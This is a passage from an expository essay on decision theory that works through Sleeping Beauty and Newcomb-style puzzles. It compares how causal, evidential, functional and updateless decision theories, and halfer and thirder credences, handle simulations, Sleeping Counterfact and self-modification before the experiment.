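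The simplest version has one trial. On Monday the researchers wake Beauty and have her choose between taking only an opaque box and taking both it and a transparent box. She receives nothing for this choice, but if she takes only the opaque box, they put $1,000,000 in it for Tuesday. They then erase her memory of Monday. On Tuesday they wake her and offer her the same choice, with $1,000 in the transparent box, and this time she keeps what she takes. She cannot tell the two wakings apart.

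Suppose that Beauty follows CDT and has credence q that this is the trial. If it is, one-boxing fills tomorrow's box. If it is the real choice, one-boxing costs her $1,000. She therefore one-boxes when

> q × 1,000,000 > (1 − q) × 1,000

that is, when q is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Both wakings are certain to happen, so halfers and thirders agree that q is 1/2, and one-boxing comes out $499,500 ahead. Agents who follow EDT, FDT or UDT one-box too, so this version cannot separate the four theories.

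CDT's verdict assumes that Beauty cares on Monday about what she will receive on Tuesday. If she cared only about the next few minutes, the trial would not matter to her, and she would take both boxes for the $1,000 she might be about to receive. She does not have to care much, however. If on Monday she values a dollar for her Tuesday self at w dollars, and q is 1/2, she one-boxes if w is above 0.001. The assumption is easy to accept when the same woman will collect the money, but harder to accept for a computer simulation that the predictor deletes as soon as it has its answer.

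The drug must also work well. If a clue made her 99.95% sure that it was Tuesday, a Beauty who followed CDT would take both boxes. If the clue appeared only on Tuesday, she would one-box on Monday, take both boxes on Tuesday, and leave with $1,001,000.

With several trials, as in jack's version, the rule for filling the box matters. Suppose there are two trials, and the researchers fill the box only if Beauty one-boxes in both. If she expects to take both boxes at every other waking, one-boxing now cannot fill the box, because she will take both boxes in the other trial. Always taking both boxes is therefore a CDT equilibrium, worth $1,000, and so is always one-boxing, worth $1,000,000. This cannot happen with a single trial, because the Monday and Tuesday choices then contribute separately to her total. The game is therefore additive, and Conitzer's theorem guarantees that a CDT thirder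 gets the best result.

### Could the agent be a simulation?

If the predictor works by modelling the agent's brain in a computer, jack argues, the agent cannot know whether she is herself or the model. But jack then objects that the experimenter might have merely noticed that, 94% of the time, men choose one way and women the other, and might fill the box according to the volunteer's sex. The experimenter tells the volunteer about the correlation but not which sex chooses what. The volunteer could not then seriously wonder whether she was the predictor's model, because the prediction relies only on a correlation.

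An EDT agent one-boxes here because her choice is evidence about what people of her sex do, and so about what the box contains. A CDT agent takes both boxes because the predictor runs no simulation that she might be. Under the simulation argument, then, what CDT recommends depends on how the predictor works, even if its accuracy stays the same.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction even if nobody runs a simulation. Perhaps whether she identifies with something should depend only on how it behaves. She could then treat a prediction that is certain to match her act as an exact copy of herself. This is more plausible for a predictor that follows her reasoning than for one that only checks her sex.

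Even a real copy may differ visibly from the agent. Cooper and colleagues imagine a prisoner's dilemma between twins who wear shoes of different colours. If each twin looks at her feet and rules out being the other, CDT tells both to defect. Their general theory therefore lets an agent give some credence to being anything whose behaviour depends on her own, even if it doesn't match what she observes.

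This approach differs from FDT, although both recommend one-boxing. A CDT agent who suspects that she is a simulation thinks she controls either the prediction or the real choice, but not both. An FDT agent treats her decision as determining both. With a perfect predictor, she values one-boxing $999,000 more than two-boxing, twice the difference the CDT agent calculates.

### From simulations to Generalised Generalised Thirding

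Cooper and colleagues ask when, for a given predictor, an agent can find self-locating beliefs that make the ex ante optimal policy a CDT equilibrium, or "ratifiable". They describe the predictor with a *dependence function* F, where F(p) is the probability that it fills the box if the agent one-boxes with probability p. For a predictor that runs one perfect simulation, F(p) = p. For the predictor that is right 75% of the time, F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p.

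The most direct method is to replace the predictor with independent simulations of the agent and a rule for responding to them. Cooper and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when F is a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's acts that can be written without negative coefficients. For example, no number of simulations can reproduce a predictor with F(p) = 4p(1 − p). This predictor never fills the box for an agent who always two-boxes, so the rule must leave the box empty if every simulation two-boxes. But the predictor always fills the box for an agent who one-boxes half the time, and that agent's simulations might all two-box.

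Cooper and colleagues apply the method to a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora takes the memory drug and decides at each of two wakings. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates at both. Dorothea decides once, and her payoffs are as follows.

| | Theodora cooperates twice | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

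Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate at each waking with probability

> F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave in exactly this way if, at each waking, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. On that model there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so a thirder assigns credence 1/7 to being the real one.

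CDT then has three equilibria, in which Dorothea cooperates with a probability of 0, about 0.36 or about 0.88. Her expected payoffs are about 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19 respectively. The third payoff is the highest that any policy could give her, and the second is the lowest. Dorothea would do better by cooperating slightly more or slightly less than 36% of the time, but at that probability CDT rates the two acts equally, so she has no reason under CDT to change her policy.

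If F is continuous but isn't a suitable polynomial, she can approximate it by imagining a predictor that samples her act many times, takes the observed frequencies as her policy, and applies F to them. As the number of samples grows, the best policies for the approximate problems approach the best policies for the original. Cooper and colleagues also show that if F is differentiable, she only needs a simulation model that is accurate for small departures from the policy she expects to follow.

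Generalised Generalised Thirding (GGT) does without simulations. It assigns each part of the environment that depends on the agent a weight, ρ, which reflects how strongly that part responds to small changes in her policy. Her credence that she is in position s is

> P(s) = ρ(s) · N(s) / Σ ρ(t) · N(t), summed over all positions t

where N(s) is the number of times she expects position s to occur, and ρ(s) is the weight of whatever acts there. If everything that acts is an exact copy of her and every weight is 1, this is generalised thirding. The theory also specifies what her act turns into at each position, because a predictor may only partly follow what she does.

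For the 75% predictor, a weight of 1 is permissible. The agent then gives a credence of 1/2 to being the prediction. If she is, one-boxing raises the probability of a full box from 25% to 75%, and if she isn't, it costs her $1,000. The expected gain is

> 1/2 × 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 1/2 × 1,000 = $249,500

We could instead model this predictor as one that simulates the agent only if a coin lands Tails, as in the example that resembles Sleeping Beauty. A thirder's credence in being the simulation is then 1/3, and her expected gain from one-boxing is about $332,667. She one-boxes on either model. Ex ante, one-boxing is worth $499,000 more than two-boxing. Her expected gain in each model is this amount divided by the expected number of positions, which is 2 in the first model and 1.5 in the second.

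The main theorem is that if the dependence function is differentiable, a policy is a CDT equilibrium under GGT exactly when no small change to it raises the ex ante expected payoff at a rate above zero. Tewolde and colleagues found the same condition for forgetful agents without predictors. The best policy always meets this condition, but a bad policy can meet it too.

Infinitely many sets of weights fit any given problem, and they all produce the same equilibria. The verdicts are therefore robust, but the credences are hard to interpret. If an agent can move from one credence to another with no new evidence and no change in what she should do, her credence seems to be more a device for calculation than an opinion about where she is. Cooper and colleagues do require that the credences not depend on the payoffs, so nobody can choose them separately for each problem to get the desired answer.

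### Where the method fails

These results require a continuous dependence function. Cooper and colleagues show why with an example in which the predictor poisoned a bottle of wine if it predicted that the agent would drink with any probability above zero. Drinking safe wine is worth 1 to the agent, drinking poisoned wine is worth −100, and not drinking is worth 0, so her best policy is never to drink.

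Suppose she expects to follow that policy. If she is the prediction, her choice makes no difference, because the real agent will not drink the wine whether or not it is poisoned. If she is the real agent, the wine is safe, and drinking it is worth 1. Under CDT, she should therefore drink, so never drinking is not an equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues prove that this result holds for any self-locating beliefs that give some credence to her being the real agent and none to situations that cannot arise under her policy.

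The method also requires the agent and her copies to randomise independently. In a variant of a puzzle that Oesterheld and Conitzer published in 2021, an agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. The predictor simulates her and puts $3 in the box that the simulation does not take. If the simulation takes neither, the predictor chooses a box at random. If she and the simulation randomise independently, her best policy is to take each box half the time. She then finds the $3 half the time, for an average profit of 50 cents.

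Now suppose that whatever random process she uses gives the same result for her and for the simulation. Any box she takes will be empty, so the best policy is to take neither. But if she expects to take neither, she thinks each box has an even chance of holding $3, and under CDT she should pay the dollar. Dropping the equilibrium requirement does not remove the conflict. Whatever she believes the simulation does, at least one box has at least an even chance of holding the money, so as the real agent she would rather take a box than not.

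Beauty can avoid this second problem by tossing a fresh coin at each waking, but not the first if the predictor responds to her exact probabilities and treats a tiny chance of drinking differently from no chance.

### Sleeping Newcomb

A predictor might respond to what Beauty believes as well as to what she does. *Some Variants of Sleeping Beauty*, a tongue-in-cheek collection of puzzles, includes two versions of a problem called Sleeping Newcomb. Omega predicts the credence x in Heads that Beauty will report on waking, and weights the coin based on x. As usual, she wakes once on Heads and twice on Tails.

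Suppose first that Omega makes the chance of Heads equal to x. On waking, a halfer's credence in Heads is the same as the chance of Heads, so any value she reports will be correct. A thirder counts wakings, and there are twice as many on Tails, so her credence should be

> x / (x + 2(1 − x)) = x / (2 − x)

This equals x only when x is 0 or 1. If she plans to report 1/2, she can infer that the coin is fair and that her credence should be 1/3. But if she plans to report 1/3, her credence should be 1/5, and if she then plans to report 1/5, it should be 1/9. A thirder who is certain of Heads can remain certain, but any doubt will grow until she is close to certain of Tails.

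*Some Variants of Sleeping Beauty* suggests in a footnote that if every credence works, Beauty should arguably choose 0 or 1, since she would then be both certain and right. Evidence cannot favor either choice, because each belief makes itself true. But a bet can give her a practical reason to prefer one. If the researchers offer Bet A at each waking, a Beauty who is certain of Heads accepts and wins 11, while one who is certain of Tails declines and wins nothing. Because her belief affects the coin, her winnings depend on which belief she has as well as on whether it is accurate.

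In the other version, suppose that Omega makes the chance of Heads 1 − x. A halfer needs x = 1 − x, so her only stable credence is 1/2. For a thirder, the condition is

> x = (1 − x) / ((1 − x) + 2x) = (1 − x) / (1 + x)

which gives x² + 2x − 1 = 0. The only positive solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.414, and the chance of Heads is then about 0.586. Another footnote asks whether rationality requires Beauty to have irrational credences.

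Neither a halfer nor a thirder can reach the stable value by repeatedly correcting her last answer, so both have to solve the equation instead. For example, a thirder who starts at 1/2 moves to 1/3 and then back to 1/2.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar loop in action, Death in Damascus. A traveller can stay in Damascus or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and survival is worth $1,000,000 to her. Death has perfectly predicted where she will be and will meet her there. A CDT agent prefers to flee if she expects to stay, and to stay if she expects to flee. She can settle only when she thinks she is 50.05% likely to stay, because the two options then look equally good. An FDT agent stays, because she expects Death to be wherever she goes and would rather keep the $1,000.

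*Some Variants of Sleeping Beauty* also mentions an "epistemic CDT" that starts from a uniform prior. Presumably such an agent holds Omega's prediction fixed while she decides what to believe, and initially considers every bias of the coin equally likely. The average chance of Heads is then 1/2, so a halfer reports 1/2 and a thirder 1/3 in both versions. The thirder's answer is unsatisfactory because once she notices that she will report 1/3, she can work out how Omega weighted the coin and see that 1/3 is the wrong credence.

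### Sleeping Counterfact

*Some Variants of Sleeping Beauty* also contains Sleeping Counterfact, which combines Beauty's amnesia with Counterfactual Mugging. If a fair coin lands Tails, the researchers ask Beauty for $100 at each of her two wakings. If it lands Heads, they wake her once, ask for nothing, and give her $250 if a perfect predictor foresaw that she would have paid both times on Tails. On Sunday, a policy of paying is worth

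> 1/2 × 250 − 1/2 × 200 = +$25

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. A UDT agent pays.

The researchers ask for money only on Tails, so once they ask, halfers and thirders agree that the coin landed Tails. If Beauty follows CDT, she reasons that paying now would cost her $100 and gain her nothing. If she follows EDT, she takes paying now as evidence that she also pays on the other day, for a total loss of $200. She refuses under either theory, so the predictor, foreseeing this, gives her nothing on Heads.

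An ordinary bet, offered at each waking, could pay $250 on Heads and cost $100 on Tails. The policy of accepting it is also worth $25 on Sunday. A CDT thirder values the bet at about $16.67 and an EDT halfer values it at $25, so both accept. These are the two pairings that avoid Dutch books on ordinary bets, but both refuse to pay in Sleeping Counterfact, where the policy has the same payoffs. They refuse because Beauty makes no choice on Heads there. The predictor works out what she would have done, and she decides only when she already knows that the coin landed Tails.

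Yudkowsky and Soares would count this against CDT and EDT, because they hold that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. A Beauty who accepts the bet without knowing how the coin landed gains $25 on average, but one who first learns that it landed Tails gains nothing. A causal theorist can reply that Beauty loses the $250 because the predictor knows how she responds to the information, not because of the information itself.

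The simulation argument can make Beauty uncertain again about how the coin landed. Suppose that on Heads the predictor finds out what she would do by running one simulation of her being asked for $100. She can then no longer infer Tails from being asked, since she may be the simulation. If she is, paying earns the real Beauty $250. For an agent who cares equally about the real Beauty's money whether she is real or simulated, the puzzle is then equivalent to the ordinary bet.

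| | Request proves Tails | She may be a simulation on Heads |
|---|---|---|
| CDT halfer | −$100, refuses | +$75, pays |
| CDT thirder | −$100, refuses | +$16.67, pays |
| EDT halfer | −$200, refuses | +$25, pays |
| EDT thirder | −$200, refuses | −$50, refuses |
| Policy of always paying, judged on Sunday | +$25 | +$25 |

How the predictor simulates Beauty also matters. If it simulates both Tails wakings and rewards her only if she pays at both, a CDT agent who expects to refuse has no reason to pay. A CDT agent can get stuck taking both boxes for the same reason when there are two trials. Anyone who wants to use Sleeping Counterfact against CDT or EDT should therefore stipulate that Beauty knows she isn't a simulation.

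UDT's verdict depends on its starting point. If Beauty chose her policy just after waking, before learning whether the researchers would ask her for money, and used a thirder's credences, she would calculate

> 1/3 × 250 − 2/3 × 200 = −$50

and decide to refuse, which is the EDT thirder's error again. To get the usual verdict, she must use the probabilities she held on Sunday.

### Whether FDT updates on the request

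An FDT agent's choice depends on how the theory handles an observation. If she first became certain of Tails and then asked what her decision procedure should output, paying would cost her $200 and gain her nothing. If she kept the coin's probability at 1/2, paying would be worth $25.

An agent who follows the formula from Yudkowsky and Soares uses the request only to identify which variable to intervene on, and does not condition on it. Here the variable is the output of her procedure when someone asks her for $100. Setting that output to "pay" makes her pay twice on Tails and makes the predictor reward her on Heads. The intervention doesn't affect the coin, so Heads and Tails each keep a probability of 1/2. She therefore pays, as a UDT agent does.

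Yudkowsky and Soares's treatment of a transparent version of Newcomb's problem supports this reading. The agent can see into both boxes. The predictor, which is right 99% of the time, fills the second box only if it predicts that she will take that box alone on seeing it full. Suppose she sees that it is full. Under CDT or EDT, she compares $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for one, and takes both. Under FDT, she imagines that if her procedure output "take both" on seeing a full box, the box would probably have been empty. Assuming she would take both boxes if the second were empty, one-boxing is worth about $990,000 to her and two-boxing $11,000, so she takes only the second box.

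One formula in this discussion includes the condition that the agent has observed a full box. But the accompanying calculation still gives weight to cases in which the box is empty, so she has not updated on that observation.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question more directly in a case of blackmail. A blackmailer who predicts that an agent will pay starts a program that will do $1,000,000 of damage to each of them, and sends a letter demanding $1,000 to stop it. An agent who follows CDT or EDT pays when the letter arrives. An FDT agent refuses, because the blackmailer would probably never have sent the letter to an agent who refuses. She refuses even if she knows that the blackmailer has mispredicted and that the damage will follow, provided that such mistakes happen less than 0.1% of the time. If they are more common, refusing costs her more than $1,000 on average, so she pays. Handing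 over $100 after Tails follows the same principle of accepting a loss in one's actual situation because the rule that requires it does better on average.

This reading requires the probabilities in FDT's formula to be the ones Beauty held before the request. In an informal passage, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an agent's model of the world might already be updated on her observations. If Beauty used such a model in the formula, Tails would already be certain and she would refuse. But the formula takes the observation as a separate input, so the natural interpretation is that her probabilities should not be updated on it.

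FDT and UDT therefore agree about updating, but they can still disagree about what to choose. Suppose that on Tails the researchers ask Beauty for $100 in a white room on Monday and in a black room on Tuesday. The policies are worth the following on Sunday:

| | Pays in the black room | Refuses in the black room |
|---|---|---|
| Pays in the white room | +$25 | −$50 |
| Refuses in the white room | −$50 | $0 |

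A UDT agent compares all four policies and pays in both rooms. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for FDT sets the output for one observation at a time. If Beauty expects to refuse in the black room, and her model treats her responses to the two rooms as independent, paying in the white room looks $50 worse than refusing. Refusing in both rooms is then stable, as is paying in both. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses a whole policy at once, and this version pays in both rooms.

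## Self-modification before the experiment

In Sleeping Counterfact, a Beauty who follows CDT or EDT refuses to pay when the researchers ask, although she could see on Sunday that a policy of paying was worth $25. She might therefore pay on Sunday to prevent herself from refusing. Suppose that before she falls asleep, the researchers offer to change the rule she will follow when she wakes, and ask the most she would pay for the change. If she would pay anything, she expects her present theory to lead her to acts that she now judges too costly.

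A change Beauty makes before the experiment lasts through every waking, whether the drug is a full or a memory-only reset, because even a full reset returns her to a state in which she already has the new rule. If she makes the change after waking, it might not last through later wakings.

### Prices for Bets A and B

Accepting the offer causally determines what Beauty does at each waking and gives her no evidence about the coin, so CDT and EDT agree on how to value it. Halfers and thirders also agree, because on Sunday both assign Heads a probability of 1/2. The value of a change is the expected total under the new rule minus the expected total under the old one. The prices below were calculated for this report from the Sunday values of the two bets and are not published figures.

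A CDT halfer accepts Bet A at every waking. On Sunday, she values that policy at −4.5, so she would pay up to 4.5 for a rule that makes her decline the bet. An EDT thirder declines Bet B, although accepting it at every waking is worth 5, so she would pay up to 5 for a rule that makes her accept it.

| | Price of a rule that declines Bet A | Price of a rule that accepts Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| CDT halfer | 4.5 | 0 |
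| CDT thirder | 0 | 0 |
| EDT halfer | 0 | 0 |
| EDT thirder | 0 | 5 |
| FDT or UDT agent | 0 | 0 |

The CDT halfer could avoid the loss on Bet A by becoming a thirder or by switching to EDT. Either change is worth 4.5, so the price she would pay does not show whether her credence or her decision theory is at fault. But she should not make both changes. Suppose the researchers toss another coin to decide whether to offer Bet A or Bet B throughout the experiment. With neither change, she accepts whichever bet they offer, for an expected total of 0.25. With one change, she declines A and accepts B, for an expected total of 2.5. With both, she declines either bet and gets nothing. She would therefore pay up to 2.25 to make one change, but would want at least 0.25 in compensation for making both.

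Self-modification is worth paying for in some other games, though it is worth nothing before these bets. In Three Awakenings, a CDT agent who expects to press Right every day will get $100, whatever her view of self-locating belief. She would pay up to $100 for a rule that always presses Left, or about $121 for one that presses Right with 15% probability each day. In Conitzer's coloured rooms, an EDT agent who treats her choices in the white and black rooms as correlated would pay up to 3 for a rule that declines the room bet.

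### Choosing an updating rule

A CDT halfer who becomes a thirder because of Bet A is choosing her beliefs for the money they will earn her. She could instead choose them for accuracy, and Schwarz asks which way of updating Beauty should adopt on Sunday to make her later beliefs as close to the truth as possible.

He measures closeness by any *strictly proper* score, meaning one on which an agent always expects her own probabilities to score better than any others. With squared error, for example, if Beauty wakes with credence x in Heads, her penalty is (1 − x)² if the coin lands Heads and x² if it lands Tails.

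On Tails she has this credence twice, so she must decide how to count the two wakings. If she averages over them, her expected penalty on Sunday is

> 1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/2 × x²

which is lowest at x = 1/2. If she adds them, it is

> 1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/2 × 2x²

which is lowest at x = 1/3. Averaging makes her a halfer and adding makes her a thirder.

Schwarz defends averaging accuracy scores rather than adding them. Someone may be unsure whether she frequently splits into several copies, as one interpretation of quantum mechanics implies. Adding would require her to grow ever more confident that she does, without any relevant evidence. If accuracy scores are positive, adding also implies that splitting into many people with badly inaccurate beliefs is better for accuracy than remaining one person with accurate beliefs.

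He still grants that Beauty's evidence when she wakes supports 1/3. He thinks that following a good rule for revising beliefs over time can conflict with believing what one's present evidence supports, and he suggests that this conflict may explain some of the long disagreement between halfers and thirders.

Suppose next that the researchers will tell Beauty the day as soon as she wakes. Schwarz shows that, with averaging, the best credence in Heads on Monday is 2/3. Heads-Monday has a weight of 1/2, but Tails-Monday has only 1/4, because Tails-Tuesday has the other 1/4. On Sunday, Beauty therefore chooses to be a halfer of Lewis's kind rather than a double halfer, whose credence in Heads on Monday would be 1/2.

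Draper and Pust's bookmaker exploits that rule with his Monday bet, which a Lewisian halfer accepts although she values it at −3.5 on Sunday. If she knew the bet was coming, she would pay up to 3.5 for a rule that left her credence in heads at 1/2 on Monday, even though this would make her beliefs less accurate by Schwarz's measure. How much she would pay to change her belief rule therefore depends on whether she wants money or accuracy.

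### The Wednesday problem

Even an agent who cares only about accuracy may need a decision theory to choose her updating rule. In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz discusses a question from Kenny Easwaran about how confident Beauty should be on Wednesday, after the experiment, that the coin landed Heads. The obvious answer is 1/2, but halfers have surprising difficulty deriving it.

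Before going back to sleep, Beauty can plan what credence in Heads to have when she next wakes. If it is Monday and the coin landed Tails, her plan has no effect, because the drug will reset her beliefs. If she is a Lewisian halfer, she gives this case a credence of 1/4. Ignoring it leaves 1/2 for Heads and 1/4 for Tails-Tuesday, which suggests a Wednesday credence of 2/3 in Heads.

Schwarz thinks the answer might depend on whether we use EDT or CDT to assess the choice of plan. Under EDT, Beauty reasons that she is sure to have on Wednesday whatever credence she plans now, since on Tails she makes the same plan on both nights. Her credence in Heads is 1/2, so she should plan to have credence 1/2.

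For CDT, Schwarz uses a bet as an analogy. A ticket pays $1 on Heads. On Tails-Tuesday the buyer loses the price x that she paid. On Tails-Monday she loses y, the price that her perfect twin paid in the same situation. Buying is worth

> 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/4 × x − 1/4 × y = 1/2 − 3x/4 − y/4

If the twin paid nothing, she should pay up to 67 cents, and if the twin paid a dollar, up to 33 cents. Her maximum price equals the twin's payment only at 50 cents. Schwarz takes this to suggest that CDT also supports a Wednesday credence of 1/2, but says he is not sure how to show it directly.

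A direct calculation with squared error gives a different answer. A CDT halfer who plans credence x expects a penalty of

> 1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/4 × x² + 1/4 × y²

where y is the credence she will plan on Tuesday if it is now Monday and the coin landed Tails. She cannot affect y tonight, so she ignores the last term, and the rest is lowest at x = 2/3. The ticket is a poor analogy because a buyer can avoid her twin's loss by not buying, whereas Beauty will have some credence on Wednesday whatever she plans tonight.

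A CDT thirder gives each of the three cases a credence of 1/3. Only two of them depend on her plan, so she plans to have a credence of 1/2 on Wednesday. An EDT thirder plans on 1/3. The two pairings that Briggs found safe from Dutch books, CDT with thirding and EDT with halving, are also the two that reach the obvious answer of 1/2. On Sunday, all of these agents would want their Wednesday credence to be 1/2, so a CDT halfer has a reason to set hers to 1/2 in advance.

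### Newcomb's problem with an early or a late scan

When a predictor is involved, the amount a CDT agent would pay to modify herself depends on when the predictor examines her. Suppose Beauty will play Newcomb's problem once, after she wakes, against a predictor who works from a brain scan and never errs. On Sunday the researchers offer to make her a one-boxer.

If the predictor scans her after the change, a CDT agent expects the change to make the predictor fill the box. She will get $1,000,000 with the new rule and $1,000 without it, so she would pay up to $999,000 for the change. If the predictor were right only 99% of the time, she would pay up to $979,000. Even Schwarz, who calls one-boxers irrational, regards it as uncontroversial that someone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. By commitment he means what Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne called "binding"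 in 2004, where the later self carries out the plan without making a decision.

Suppose the predictor scanned her on Saturday and has already filled the box or left it empty. A CDT agent thinks the change cannot affect the contents and would only make her leave $1,000 behind, so she refuses unless someone pays her more than $1,000. Yet the predictor is as accurate as before, because it foresaw on Saturday how she would respond to Sunday's offer. Anyone who accepts will find a million dollars in the box.

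Agents who follow EDT, FDT or UDT already one-box, so they pay nothing in either case. Problems where EDT agents do badly, such as Sleeping Counterfact, show how EDT treats timing. The table gives the value of a change that makes Beauty one-box in Newcomb's problem, or pay in Sleeping Counterfact, where she knows she is not a simulation.

| | Newcomb, scan after change | Newcomb, scan before change | Counterfact, scan after change | Counterfact, scan before change |
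|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | +$999,000 | −$1,000 | +$25 | −$100 |
| EDT | $0 | $0 | +$25 | +$25 |
| FDT or UDT | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the scan in Sleeping Counterfact comes before the agent can modify herself, a CDT agent treats the $250 reward on Heads as already settled. To her, the change would only cost $200 on Tails, or $100 on average. An EDT agent takes her acceptance as evidence that the predictor foresaw it, so she values the change at $25 whether the scan comes before or after it. But once she learns that the coin landed Tails, she values it at −$200. A CDT agent must therefore change before the scan, and an EDT agent before she learns how the coin landed.

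The zeros depend on the predictor foreseeing the change. Suppose Saturday's predictor worked out only what Beauty would do under her original rule. An FDT or EDT agent would then find a full box whatever the researchers did to her on Sunday, so she would pay up to $1,000 for a rule that takes both boxes. The standard problem excludes such a predictor because it would be wrong about anyone who changed.

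### Son of CDT

A CDT agent who can install any rule she likes will not turn herself into an FDT agent. Suppose she will play Newcomb's problem twice after waking, once against a predictor who scanned her on Saturday and once against a predictor who will scan her after she modifies herself on Sunday. Let p be her probability that the Saturday predictor has filled its box.

| Rule installed on Sunday | Value by CDT's calculation | What an agent with this rule receives |
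|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes each time | $1,000,000 × p + $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Take one box each time | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Take both against the early scan, one against the late scan | $1,000,000 × p + $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |

Whatever p is, the third rule looks best to her by at least $1,000, so she installs it. Decision theorists call the resulting agent "son of CDT". According to Arbital's online reference entry *Son of CDT*, this agent one-boxes if Omega examined it, but takes both boxes if Omega predicted its choice by examining its CDT parent. Any further agents it creates keep the same cutoff, the moment when the original CDT agent wrote the first successor.

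The hybrid's choice depends on whether the change affected the prediction, not on when the prediction was made. If a predictor fills its box on Tuesday using a scan from Saturday, before the change, the hybrid still takes both boxes because the prediction does not depend on the change.

A reader called dxu, commenting on Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021), which rejects CDT, considers two CDT agents who reach a better decision theory by talking to each other. If Omega made its prediction before they talked, they will still take both boxes, even if Omega foresaw how the conversation would end. dxu concludes that a CDT agent cannot fully repair itself. Vladimir Nesov adds that we can think of such an agent as not caring about anything outside its causal future. Changing its rule prevents it from losing more of its values but does not restore those it has already lost.

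Memory loss alone creates no such gap. A change made on Sunday can causally affect every waking, so a CDT halfer who modifies herself before the experiment can adopt the ex ante optimal policy for Bets A and B, or for Three Awakenings. She falls short only if something in the problem depends on what she was like before the change.

### The argument in *Timeless Decision Theory*

The best-known use of self-modification against CDT is in Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), which proposes a forerunner of FDT. He calls a decision algorithm *reflectively inconsistent* if an agent who uses it wishes she had a different one. A CDT agent who expects to face Newcomb's problem is reflectively inconsistent, because by her own causal reasoning she would do better to add an exception that makes her one-box in that problem. Yudkowsky notes that she might prefer a third algorithm to both CDT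 and the amended version, and son of CDT is an example.

He does not think such a wish always shows irrationality. In his Alphabetical Box problem, a superintelligence threatens to kill an agent's daughter unless the agent chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. An agent who could rewrite herself would add an exception for this one occasion, and she would be right to. The threat is not evidence about whether weighing consequences is a good way to decide.

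Yudkowsky therefore restricts the argument to *decision-determined* problems, in which the outcome depends only on what kind of choice the agent makes, not on how she reaches it. The usual Newcomb's problem qualifies because the predictor treats all one-boxers alike. Nozick's original version does not, because his predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to decide by tossing a coin. The kind of choice an agent makes is the act she finally performs, not an earlier resolution, so the predictor in a decision-determined problem must take Sunday's change into account.

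He then describes an agent, Gloria, who works out how each kind of choice fares in a decision-determined problem and makes the one that fares best. Gloria does no better than a CDT agent who can commit to one-boxing if both know in advance that they will face Newcomb's problem. She does better if they learn of the problem only after the predictor has moved. By then the CDT agent sees no point in committing, but Gloria still one-boxes and finds the box full.

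A causal theorist can reply that wanting to commit early is consistent, because only an early commitment causes the box to be full. Yudkowsky answers with a case in which an evidential theorist needs the same excuse. In Newcomb's Soda, each subject in a trial drinks one of two sodas, assigned at random, without knowing which. The Chocolate Soda earns her $1,000,000 and gives her an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream. The Vanilla Soda earns her nothing and gives her an unconscious desire for vanilla. She then picks an ice cream, and gets an extra $1,000 if she picks vanilla. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who picked each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

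An EDT agent choosing a flavor after drinking the soda values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so she eats chocolate. Before she drinks, however, committing to a flavor gives her no evidence about which soda she will get. She then values a commitment to vanilla at $501,000 and one to chocolate at $500,000, so she would pay up to $1,000 to commit to vanilla. Afterwards, she can excuse the change by saying that her early and late decisions provide different evidence about the soda, just as the CDT agent says that hers have different effects. Yudkowsky argues that if we reject the EDT agent's excuse because the subject who eats vanilla gets the same payoff whenever she decided to, we should reject the CDT agent's excuse for the same reason.

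James Joyce defended the causal theorist in 1999 through two characters, Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000, and Irene, who leaves it. Rachel can admit that she wishes she were like Irene. According to Joyce, she envies the options Irene had and need not approve of Irene's choice. Yudkowsky replies that Irene got rich only because she is someone who takes one box. Carlsmith also rejects CDT but is cautious about this argument. He notes that if Omega paid millions to people who believe that Paris is in Ohio, it could be rational to acquire that belief, but it would still be false. He suggests that the argument needs to be restricted to fair cases, or to changes that help in a wide range of situations.

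Yudkowsky calls a problem *action-determined* if the only thing about the agent that matters is what she has already done. He holds that no agent can do better in such problems than one who follows CDT, so a CDT agent never wishes to change. Three Awakenings, which involves memory loss, appears to be a counterexample. The payment depends only on which buttons Beauty presses, yet a CDT agent can end up with only $100 and would pay on Sunday to become someone who presses Left. Yudkowsky may have meant his claim to cover only agents who remember their earlier choices. In any case, a CDT agent can wish to follow a different rule even when nobody predicts her choices.

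### When an agent has no reason to change

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for conditions under which an agent never wants to change its own rule, and they present their proofs as sketches. Their formal model treats memory as part of what an agent observes, so a Beauty who has forgotten Monday can make the same observation on both days.

Their first theorem concerns the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once. Take any policy that includes a self-modification. There is another policy under which the agent only pretends to modify herself and then does voluntarily whatever the modification would have forced her to do. Demski and colleagues assume that two policies are equally good if they lead to the same outward behaviour, a condition they call Policy Fairness. The policy with the modification is then no better than the one without it, so the agent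 has no reason to pay for the modification. (She may still accept a harmless one for free.)

Policy Fairness excludes the Alphabetical Box. It also excludes the case where Saturday's predictor considered only Beauty's original rule, because someone the researchers turned into a two-boxer would then find more money than someone who had always been one.

Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because an agent who chooses everything in one calculation never has to trust a later decision, and no realistic agent could plan for every situation in advance. They want a result for an agent who does not know what she will later choose.

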